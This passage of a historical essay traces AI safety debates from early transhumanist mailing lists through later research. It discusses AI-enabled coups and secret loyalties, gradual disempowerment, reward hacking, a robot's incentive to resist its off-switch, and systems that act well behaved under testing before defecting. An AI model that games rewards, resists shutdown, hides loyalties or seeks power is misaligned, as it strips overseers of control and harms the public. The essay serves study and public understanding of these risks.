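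He also answered the fear that the Singularity would benefit only the rich. A friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology would have no interest in anyone's money, and he imagined it offering each of the world's six billion people an equal share of the solar system. He saw no good reason for it not to acquire as much power as possible. He argued that people abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that an AI has no such ancestors. Omohundro's later argument that AIs would seek resources weakens this reassurance, because it doesn't depend on an evolved appetite for power.

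According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a pseudonymous blog post, only five people attended when Yudkowsky presented the idea at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. The idea also had critics on the mailing lists. A contributor to the extropians' list thought the Sysop would have the same problem as enlightened despots, who need accurate information about everybody's preferences and cannot get it. This resembles More's argument that no group of experts could understand a whole society. The contributor also warned that a guardian searching for threats might run into one that killed everyone, whereas some people would have survived if humanity had been freer and more scattered.

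On SL4 in December 2001, Jeff Bone pointed out that Americans were already losing some of their civil liberties because of fear of terrorism, and he worried that people would again give up freedom for safety. Atkins, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, had told him that the institute was building a mind that would decide for itself what to become, not a Sysop. Yudkowsky had also described the Sysop as his prediction of what a friendly superintelligence would choose, not something he meant to program in. On both accounts, the AI would make the decision instead of its programmers, and other people would still have no say in it.

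*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) supplied a more general term, defining a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligence. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers could not. He knew that a singleton could be a tyranny, but his definition doesn't help anyone work out how to get a good one.

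### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If the programmers were not going to rule, the AI needed some other source of goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where these improved wishes agreed and otherwise leave the choice open.

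He explained "volition" with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A follows his instructions but doesn't give him what he wants. The proposal applies the same distinction to moral questions that Fred might change his mind about only after years of thought.

Yudkowsky wanted to keep an AI's programmers from imposing their own wishes on everyone else. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anybody else. He tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers cautious enough to worry that they might be wrong, who ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse, so they can only recommend a rule that they would accept themselves, such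 as including everyone and allowing for one's own mistakes. Yudkowsky said he was trying to follow the advice they would give him.

The rule also applied to his own politics. He wrote that he used to be the sort of libertarian who would forbid even the smallest interference without consent, but that he was no longer sure. When a questioner objected that the majority's extrapolated wishes might coerce a minority, he replied that writing a bill of rights into the AI would amount to taking over the world. He admitted that if most people turned out to be selfish at heart, 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. His only safeguard was to let the programmers, or a "Last Judge" they appointed, look at the result and switch the machine off. They could not steer it, but they could try again with a different method. He thought they should get three attempts at most.

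Yudkowsky acknowledged that the programmers would still choose whose minds the AI read and how it extrapolated them. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, compared the scheme to Leninism, in which a party claims to know the masses' true interests better than they do. He quoted Yudkowsky on "the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition". The quotation is a little unfair, because in the same answer Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to agree with it. But Hughes was right that there was a problem, because people would be free to disagree with the machine but unable to remove it.

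### If nobody can aim it

Yudkowsky thought the hard part of the work was making a superintelligence pursue any chosen goal without wiping people out. Until somebody could do that, he thought, the builder's intentions would make no difference. People occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would not help al-Qaeda or anyone else. He thought well-meaning university researchers with venture capital would leave the solar system just as dead, and were far more likely to do it first.

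This argument depends on how reliably engineers can build the AI they intend. Suppose, for illustration, that the first builder is equally likely to be public-spirited or a would-be tyrant, and that builders only sometimes get the AI they intended.

| Chance that builders get what they intended | Good outcome | Tyranny | Accident nobody wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 45% | 45% | 10% |

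In the first row, having only public-spirited builders would raise the chance of a good outcome to just 5%, while perfect engineering would raise it to 50%. In the second row, perfect engineering would add only five percentage points, while public-spirited builders would double the chance to 90%. Who controls AI therefore matters more as the engineering improves, and better engineering helps tyrants as well as everyone else. Working on the engineering first makes sense if the first row describes the world and there will be time for politics later.

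Yudkowsky also discouraged people from discussing the second problem early. In 2004 he announced that anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what humanity's extrapolated volition would decide had to donate to the Singularity Institute. A donation of $10 covered 48 hours and $1,000 covered the time until the Singularity, but people could still point out flaws in the proposal without donating.

### Hibbard's objection

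Yudkowsky had attacked Bill Hibbard's plan for machines that recognised happy faces. Hibbard thought the institute was neglecting the more dangerous problem. He objected mainly to a passage in *Creating Friendly AI* where Yudkowsky had written that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get Friendliness right, and that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) answered that history showed it was dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions.

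Hibbard expected the values of the most powerful AIs to come from the organisations that paid for them. Companies would give their machines the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. Individual researchers might have the crucial ideas and want to help humanity, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their work or seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make these organisations protect everyone's interests, and that this would require an agency to monitor AI development. He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, which would let a rich organisation define them to suit itself.

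Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem was people doing it by accident. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that a person with such deep understanding would use it for something as "small and mean" as profit or military power. Anyone without that understanding would get an AI that did something else entirely, so people struggling over its values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

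The weak point is the assumption that skilled people are also decent. Brilliant physicists built nuclear weapons for Stalin. Yudkowsky believed that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, yet he expected sufficiently skilled AI designers to be kind. Humans have more in common with each other than with an arbitrary machine, but many clever people throughout history have wanted power.

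He also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. Among them were that AIs are only tools, that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate, and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. If a program could not rapidly improve itself, he might dismiss its effects on society as "ordinary politics". Hibbard protested that he had never called AI safety easy, but he defended official inspection because governments already inspected nuclear power stations. Hibbard also gave examples of what people could fight over. An AI designed to maximise profits might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one designed for military victory might kill a lot of people.

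Ben Goertzel suggested that their underlying disagreement was about speed. If a program could go from modest intelligence to superintelligence almost overnight, regulators would have no time to act. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, during which frightened voters would demand action whether researchers liked it or not. He thought a ban on AI was impossible and put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 100%. But he wrote that regulating experiments would be counterproductive while nothing close to real intelligence was in sight. In 2003, both men opposed immediate regulation of AI research, but they disagreed about whether anyone should prepare for it.

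### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky then challenged supporters of regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would also improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that every supporter had so far failed to meet the challenge.

Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003 that his rule covered any machine that could learn and performed more than a set number of operations per second, which he guessed should be about 10^15. The machine's only initial value would have to be human happiness, which experts in human behaviour would have trained it to recognise. Harmless uses could get exemptions after an inspection.

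Hibbard wrote much more about enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could develop such machines, with several designs competing inside it. Since few factories make chips, manufacturers could design powerful ones to stop working if too many were linked without an inspection certificate. The most powerful chips would go only to inspected computing centres. Police would recruit informers among illegal projects, and treaties would ban military use and set up inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A milder version would license private projects and put inspectors inside their design teams. He admitted that he had no experience of regulation and listed ways the plan could fail, such as Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations and hiring geniuses to build an unsafe AI in Kazakhstan.

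Yudkowsky objected that vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy Hibbard's rule, and that the AI would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with them. He added that "there is no divine right of democracy" and thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. He thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty about democracy and wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

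The mannequins are a good objection to the goal Hibbard wanted to require, but not to his limits on computing power, his control of chips or his inspections, which could just as well enforce a better rule or a complete ban. His computing limit is now much too low, since a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. But regulators can raise it, and Hibbard had come much closer to meeting the challenge than Yudkowsky acknowledged.

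Hibbard repeatedly raised the question of enforcement. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) predicted that if the institute got close to real AI, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He said this had happened to George Davida, a professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. In May 2006 he sent organisers of the first Singularity Summit a question for Yudkowsky, asking whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, wanted to know how anyone but a government would enforce its design. The question was fair because publishing a safe design doesn't stop other people from using a dangerous one.

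Hibbard had a good reason for thinking that AI would tempt the powerful more than nuclear weapons do. An elite that uses nuclear weapons destroys factories and loses legitimacy, but he argued in *Open Source AI* that an elite that uses AI selfishly loses nothing and becomes more powerful. He proposed publishing AI designs so that the public could check them, although this would also make them available to criminals.

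### Transhumanists who wanted a strong state

In a 2006 email about the same summit, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard complained that no speaker supported regulation and suggested James Hughes as a speaker. Hughes had defended the state from inside the movement for years. In *Why democratic transhumanism*, a message to the extropians' list, he called anarcho-capitalism "bad social science" because markets depend on the rule of law. He compared Russia in the 1990s, which had markets without a working state, with Germany and Sweden. He also thought people would be less afraid of new technologies if transhumanists explained how governments could regulate them.

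Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, developed this into a political programme. Twentieth-century politics had divided people over economics and culture, and he expected human enhancement to divide them along a third line, so someone could want both longer lives and a welfare state. Hughes accepted safety regulation. He also wanted public healthcare to cover the new technologies and governments to support workers replaced by machines. According to Utne's *Humanity*, a magazine article on the movement, democratic transhumanists saw social controls as crucial to their hopes, while libertarian ones tended to denounce all regulation.

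Transhumanists often distrusted government, but transhumanism did not require this distrust. In 2005 and 2007, the World Transhumanist Association asked its members whether multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing political system. Two-thirds said it was, and a third did not. Hughes also quotes More, who hoped to improve on "monkey politics", and Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's early funder, who wanted to escape from politics altogether. Hughes himself, one of the movement's best-known figures, wanted more democracy. But his programme was mostly about access to medicine and enhancement, and barely addressed who should control a superintelligence.

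### A softer answer in 2012

Hibbard resumed the argument in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. Hibbard worried less that an AI would fail to learn human values and kill everyone as a result than that it would learn its wealthy owners' values perfectly and dominate everyone else for them. He thought the political problems were harder than the technical ones.

Nine years after Yudkowsky had said there was nothing to fight over, Muehlhauser was not sure whether the technical or the political problems were harder. He argued that most possible goals would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone, and that getting the first one to pursue human values was like making the first atom bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He suggested persuading a few leading researchers to put safety first. He also considered having governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass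 destruction, but feared that this might start an arms race. When Hibbard proposed educating the public, Muehlhauser doubted that most people could make wise decisions about anything so complicated, though he thought experts might do just as badly. He ended by saying he was very worried about an AI that served a small group, and equally worried about well-meaning builders who underestimated unintended consequences.

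A reader who commented on their exchange still saw little to fear from a selfish owner. The commenter reasoned that if an exclusive club built an AI for itself but spent 0.001% of its resources on things that everybody else cared about, the outcome would be only 100,000 times worse than a fair one. The commenter considered this negligible compared with the difference between a friendly AI and an unfriendly one. Calculations like this can make almost total domination seem tolerable because the numbers are astronomical. If 10^45 lives are at stake, dividing by 100,000 still leaves 10^40.

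### Power comes back

By 2025, people could usually direct AI systems well enough for the owner's wishes to matter a great deal. The systems still misbehaved, but companies sold them because they usually did roughly what customers asked. The world had moved partway from the first row of the table towards the second, without the deep understanding Yudkowsky had thought this would take.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to go along with a coup. A head of state might openly insist on AI systems that obey only him. A company executive might hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army later buys, and the loyalty could spread if those systems helped to train their successors. A small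 group might also keep the best tools for hacking, planning and weapons design to itself. They recommend rules against AI that helps with coups, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for more than one institution.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower danger that could arise without anyone plotting to seize power. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. If machines provided all of these, a government could ignore its people, as some oil states can. Competition would push companies and countries to replace people with machines one sensible step at a time, and each step would leave the public with less power to object to the next. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. The argument relies on historical comparisons,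 and nobody knows how quickly people would lose influence or whether voters would stop the process while they still could. The early community's plans for building the AI correctly would not have prevented this kind of loss of control unless the AI also took charge of the economy and politics.

AI companies have begun to write these concerns into their own rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to think and behave. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have always needed, and to refuse to help them even if Anthropic is the one asking. Anthropic counts a takeover by a group of people, including its own staff, among the worst possible outcomes. Yudkowsky had also wanted to stop programmers from hijacking the future, but he wanted a superintelligence to act for everyone at once, whereas Anthropic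 wants Claude to help keep power spread out. The protection is limited because whoever controls the training can train the refusal away, which is why Davidson and his co-authors wanted outsiders to do the checking.

### From unworkable rules to a worldwide halt

In 2001 Yudkowsky dismissed bans on AI along with regulation. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that anyone who claimed they could stop computing worldwide should first abolish nuclear weapons as a test case. He expected a ban to leave AI to states that ignored it and then, as computers got cheaper, to smaller factions and finally to a lone hacker in a basement.

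Yudkowsky now campaigns for strict government limits on AI. In March 2023 he wrote in Time that governments should shut down all large training runs, track every AI chip sold, and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, to persuade the major powers to stop frontier AI development. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested in their book that nobody should own more than eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring. Eight of those chips can perform roughly 10^16 operations per second, about ten times the limit Hibbard guessed in 2003. The methods are also similar: a threshold for computing power, controls on chips, inspections and a treaty. The main difference is that Hibbard wanted a government to build safe AI, while MIRI wants nobody to build a superintelligence until someone knows how to do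 it safely.

Two developments help explain the reversal. MIRI had lost hope of solving the technical problem in time, and AI had turned out to need enormous numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected brilliant researchers to matter more than big computers. A halt avoids one of his old complaints about regulators, because an inspector can count chips without understanding an AI's goals. But his other objections to a ban apply to his own proposal. Countries may still cheat, and better algorithms may let people do more with fewer chips. He judges those risks smaller than the risk of carrying on. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt would also hold a lot of power, which should worry anyone who takes *AI-Enabled Coups* seriously.

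### Ideology or a sensible order of work?

There is a fairly strong case that the early safety community tackled problems in a reasonable order. A handful of people who expected an AI to become superintelligent almost overnight had good reason to start with the problem that would kill everyone no matter who owned the AI. They also thought about power. Yudkowsky thought harder than most AI researchers of his time about how to keep himself from ruling the world, and he was willing to leave his own libertarianism out of the AI's design.

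Their hostility to government is harder to defend in this way, because it stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky opposed regulation because it would slow the race against nanotechnology. A year later he had decided that an AI would not be good unless its designers made it so, which might have been a reason to welcome some delay. He still opposed regulation, but now because he thought officials would enforce the wrong design. His opposition probably rested on something other than these arguments, most likely the politics he grew up with.

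Putting the technical work first was also no reason to discourage others from working on the politics. A public movement for safe AI would have taken little from the institute's tiny budget, and if such movements take decades to grow, waiting until the engineers had finished was a bad plan. It is less clear that anyone could have built such a movement. Hibbard tried for years, including by writing letters to the New York Times, and admitted in 2012 that he had not been very effective.

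## What changed when machine learning researchers joined?

Until about 2012, hardly anyone who built AI for a living worked on the danger that worried the Singularity Institute. Over the next eight years, machine learning researchers and donors who could pay them took over the subject. Much of the old worry survived under new names, so some of the apparent change in priorities was only new wording. But misuse, war and a gradual loss of control also became respectable concerns for safety researchers.

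### A donor's objections

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, whose readers kept asking about the institute. He wrote for GiveWell (2010) that he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it was a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think donating to the institute was a good use of money.

Two years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky explained why. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the institute's AI was friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched it on. He quoted Wei Dai, the cryptographer from the extropians' list, who pointed out that cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that the institute was proposing "the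 world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" with no experiment beforehand.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows you the best one, which you can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. He expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all software does, and he thought such a tool could help people solve the problem of Friendliness. Someone might still launch an agent to gain power before their rivals, but he thought anyone that reckless would be unlikely to take the time to apply the institute's theory. He favored security measures to stop such people, which is close to what Hibbard had been saying about enforcement.

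Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

The argument about tools has held up poorly. You can see that a route goes through a lake, but nobody could check a million-step plan for curing cancer. Companies have also deliberately turned their chatbots into agents, because customers would rather have the work done than read a description of it. Karnofsky's point about feedback has held up much better, and it became the main difference between the institute's approach and the one that replaced it.

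Karnofsky rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of the institute being right would justify a donation, and suspected that withholding money would help its mission more than giving would. But he found reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and planned to look into it. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks and did not believe in a very sharp line between those and existential risks, though Bostrom's ranking depended on that line.

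Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and mostly gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Many of its staff were effective altruists, who calculate where money and careers will do the most good and direct them there. In 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI a priority. That year it gave $5.5 million to start a research centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and $500,000 to MIRI, as the institute was by then called. In 2017 it committed $30 million to the new AI company OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Karnofsky had come to support the cause, but most of this money went to people who trained neural networks.

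### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by a university press in 2014, made a book-length case for fearing a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Most earlier versions of the argument had been blog posts and conference papers. Bill Gates recommended the book, and Elon Musk warned his followers that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book describes many ways AI could go wrong, but most readers seem to remember the one in which a single AI rapidly takes over the world.

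In early January 2015, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and several prominent professors met the early safety community in a San Juan hotel, at a meeting they had helped to organise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme and the people in the group photograph, who include Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson, Vinge and Hibbard. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded the Singularity Institute, helped to pay for the meeting.

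One of the four main sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered the old worry. Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn spoke, and Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on the panel. The other sessions covered AI's effect on jobs, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and law and ethics, including military systems and who should pay when a driverless car kills someone. Liability and unemployment had been side issues at best on the extropians' lists.

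A week later the participants published an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports more than 70 early signatories, including Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The research priorities that accompanied the letter covered technical, legal and economic problems, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from another Cambridge centre. Within days, Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

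Signing a letter that asks for AI to be "robust and beneficial" commits people to little, so a professor worried about unemployment could sign it alongside someone who expected a superintelligence to kill everyone. That was probably why the letter worked. It made AI risk safe to discuss without settling how likely any particular disaster was.

### What Russell added

Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider. In late 2014 he put the argument about wrong goals in terms that any engineer would recognise. A system that optimises an objective based on only some of the variables will often push the others to extremes. A driverless car programmed to minimise journey time, without regard for its passengers, will corner as hard as the tyres allow. The reasoning is the same as in the paperclip example, but it also applies to systems that are not superintelligent.

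In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark complained that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and the physicist Max Tegmark ran the Future of Life Institute. Like the transhumanists before them, the three expected enormous benefits from AI and gave that as a reason for the research.

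Russell's group also made progress on Omohundro's problem of the machine that resists being switched off. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues considered a robot that wants what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the robot is thinking of doing something that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing 10 points:

- If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
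- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits, and the owner switches it off only when the action would be harmful, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, and nobody had to program it to obey. But this incentive depends on the robot's doubt about whether its action is good. If it is 99% sure, acting at once is worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth at most 9.9, so the robot does better by acting at once if its owner makes the wrong decision more than 1% of the time. A very confident machine would again behave as Omohundro expected.

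### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which did more than any other paper to make AI safety an ordinary part of machine learning. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, an objective that takes too much time or effort to check often, or the right objective but a bad way of learning it.

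Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" involve a robot that cleans an office. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent from the early community's arguments.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest earlier worry |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | A paperclip maximiser uses up the Earth |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | A machine that seeks smiles wires people's faces into them |
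| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone because nobody can check every item | None as close |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket as an experiment | None as close |
| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | A network trained to spot tanks has learned the weather |

So three of the five problems were old ones. But using a broken vase as the example instead of a galactic catastrophe made it possible to test solutions, and the obvious ones don't work very well. If the designer penalises the robot for changing its surroundings, it will also try to stop other people from moving the furniture. Amodei and colleagues considered comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely do nothing. They also discussed penalising the robot for having too much influence,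 but one standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between. A button that cuts the power to a million homes therefore scores only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

The paper also described real cases of reward hacking. In one, an evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Yudkowsky had earlier made much the same point with a thought experiment about molecular smiley faces.

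"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" carefully kept its distance from Bostrom. It said that nobody needed "extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents to discuss accidents, and that such scenarios could lead to needless speculation. It listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own. The acknowledgements suggest closer ties, since they thank Karnofsky, Dewey and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and record that Paul Christiano, one of its six authors, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

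"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also listed the topics it left out: privacy, fairness, security, abuse (people using AI to attack or harm others), transparency and policy. It called research on these topics urgent and promising, a much more favorable description than Bostrom's "feel-good projects". But by 2016 the vocabulary and methods had changed far more than the choice of topic. The paper focused on accidents, in which an AI does something its makers did not intend. This was the same danger the early community had chosen, and it still left misuse and discrimination to others.

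The vocabulary used to describe AI risk mattered for recruitment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. Such researchers might well read a technical paper about a robot and a vase even if they would never finish a LessWrong essay about paperclips. The paper's own survey found that many highly skilled AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety.

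The researchers' methods mattered even more. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like one. This was an attempt at scalable oversight, since nobody had to write down what a backflip is. OpenAI later used the same approach to make its language models follow instructions, which was an important part of making ChatGPT usable. Safety research had produced something that companies wanted to buy, which brought in far more people than any argument had, but also made it harder to distinguish safety work from work on making AI sell.

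Others thought the cleaning robot example left too much out. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the problems with failures of real systems and looked for what the definitions missed. Amodei's categories all locate the fault in the technical design. If a hospital buys a program that its staff don't understand and has nobody to complain to when it fails, better training data may not solve the problem. Some safety researchers were also broadening their definition of safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey of the field by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues included monitoring and the wider systems around an AI.

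### Misuse gets its own report

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a year later (2018). They contrasted their focus on people who intend harm with existing AI safety research, which dealt with unintended harm.

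They limited themselves to technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and divided the threats into three kinds:

- Digital attacks, such as automated hacking or using a synthetic voice to impersonate someone.
- Physical attacks, such as crashing driverless cars or sending out swarms of thousands of tiny drones.
- Political attacks, such as propaganda tailored to each voter, faked videos, and surveillance that lets a government analyse everyone's messages. They thought these threats were most serious in authoritarian states.

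AI makes many of these attacks worse by removing a trade-off between quality and quantity. Suppose a fraudster can write 20 personal emails a day and one in 20 recipients falls for them, producing one victim. Sending the same crude message to 100,000 people might also produce one victim. A program that writes 100,000 personal emails as convincing as the fraudster's would produce 5,000. These numbers are only an illustration, but the report's warning about targeted phishing is based on this kind of multiplication.

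The report recommended that researchers consider the risks before publishing in especially sensitive areas, and perhaps share some systems only with approved users. Hibbard had wanted AI designs to be public, but by 2018 a good part of the safety community had started to see openness as a possible danger.

This was a real change of topic, and it came largely from people already in the safety community. Eleven of the 26 authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and another worked at Open Philanthropy. The others included Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had set "abuse" aside two years earlier. Brundage and colleagues still left out mass unemployment and the possibility that competing developers would cut corners on safety, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

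### Losing control slowly

Meanwhile, some researchers were changing their minds about how misaligned AI would cause a disaster. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that failure would probably not match the familiar picture of a powerful AI that surprises its makers and quickly overwhelms humanity, and he offered two alternatives.

In the first, which he called "going out with a whimper", AI gets very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police force, for example, wants less crime but has to measure complaints instead. Software that learns by trial and error might reduce complaints by preventing crimes, by hiding the force's failures or by making people afraid to complain. People would notice and fix some of these problems, but as the systems became harder to understand, they would have to rely on software for the fixes too, and that software would also be pursuing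 a measurable target. Shareholders would lose control even as their holdings grew on paper. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The second alternative ends in sudden catastrophe. Training keeps whatever performs well, which can include systems that seek influence, since performing well gets them more of it. Testing for good behaviour may only teach such systems to appear well behaved. Many of them might do useful work for years, with occasional failures. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could set off so many failures at once that people could not recover, and the systems would no longer gain anything by cooperating.

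Christiano added that none of these concerns was new, and he was right about the underlying problem. The idea of an AI that pleases people while it is weak and stops when it is strong comes from Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard. But Christiano's version is easier to believe because it requires companies and governments to keep handing work to machines that seem to do it well, rather than an AI that improves itself overnight or controls matter through molecular nanotechnology. One commenter feared that such a vivid story would make readers think it was the main risk. Another objected that it sounded too gentle, since AI systems that end up in control would also control the armies, and cited a Vox article whose author seemed to have missed this.

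A year later, Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal moved further from the old picture. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they deliberately focused on "prepotent" AI instead of starting from superintelligence, pointing out that a virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than it. Prepotent AI would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop it. A system might do this by inventing new technology, copying itself very fast or manipulating people.

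Their main complaint was that safety research mostly imagined one person giving instructions to one machine. If somebody solves that problem, they will sell copies, competitors will imitate them, and many powerful AIs will soon be working for many people who disagree. Even if each AI obeys its owner, the combination may produce a result nobody wants. They cited 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs helped cause a sudden crash in the American stock market.

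In Critch and Krueger's most worrying scenario, companies run entirely by machines take over mining, energy and manufacturing, and trade mainly with each other because people have nothing to sell them. The machine economy keeps growing and uses up or pollutes what humans need to live, and no single developer is responsible for it. Critch and Krueger also discussed races between developers, people becoming too dependent on machines to make good decisions, and people who release a dangerous AI on purpose. They examined 29 areas of research that might help, including ways for people with different interests to share control of one system.

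As late as 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote in their preface that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk of human extinction from AI at any length. One reason they gave was that researchers explained their work in terms of smaller, more concrete problems, as Amodei and colleagues had. This way of describing the work had become so common that Critch and Krueger, who cared about extinction, felt they had to reintroduce the word.

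Critch and Krueger defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom had. Bostrom's definition included a world where people survive but never become posthuman. They left out permanent stagnation and other disappointing futures, partly to avoid arguing about what a good future is. This removes the most transhumanist part of the idea, and almost anybody can accept what remains. Their definition also excludes a permanent tyranny that keeps its subjects alive.

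### What safety researchers believed in 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in the field in August 2020 which disasters they considered most likely. Some of the researchers were independent, and the rest came from organisations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell's centre and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

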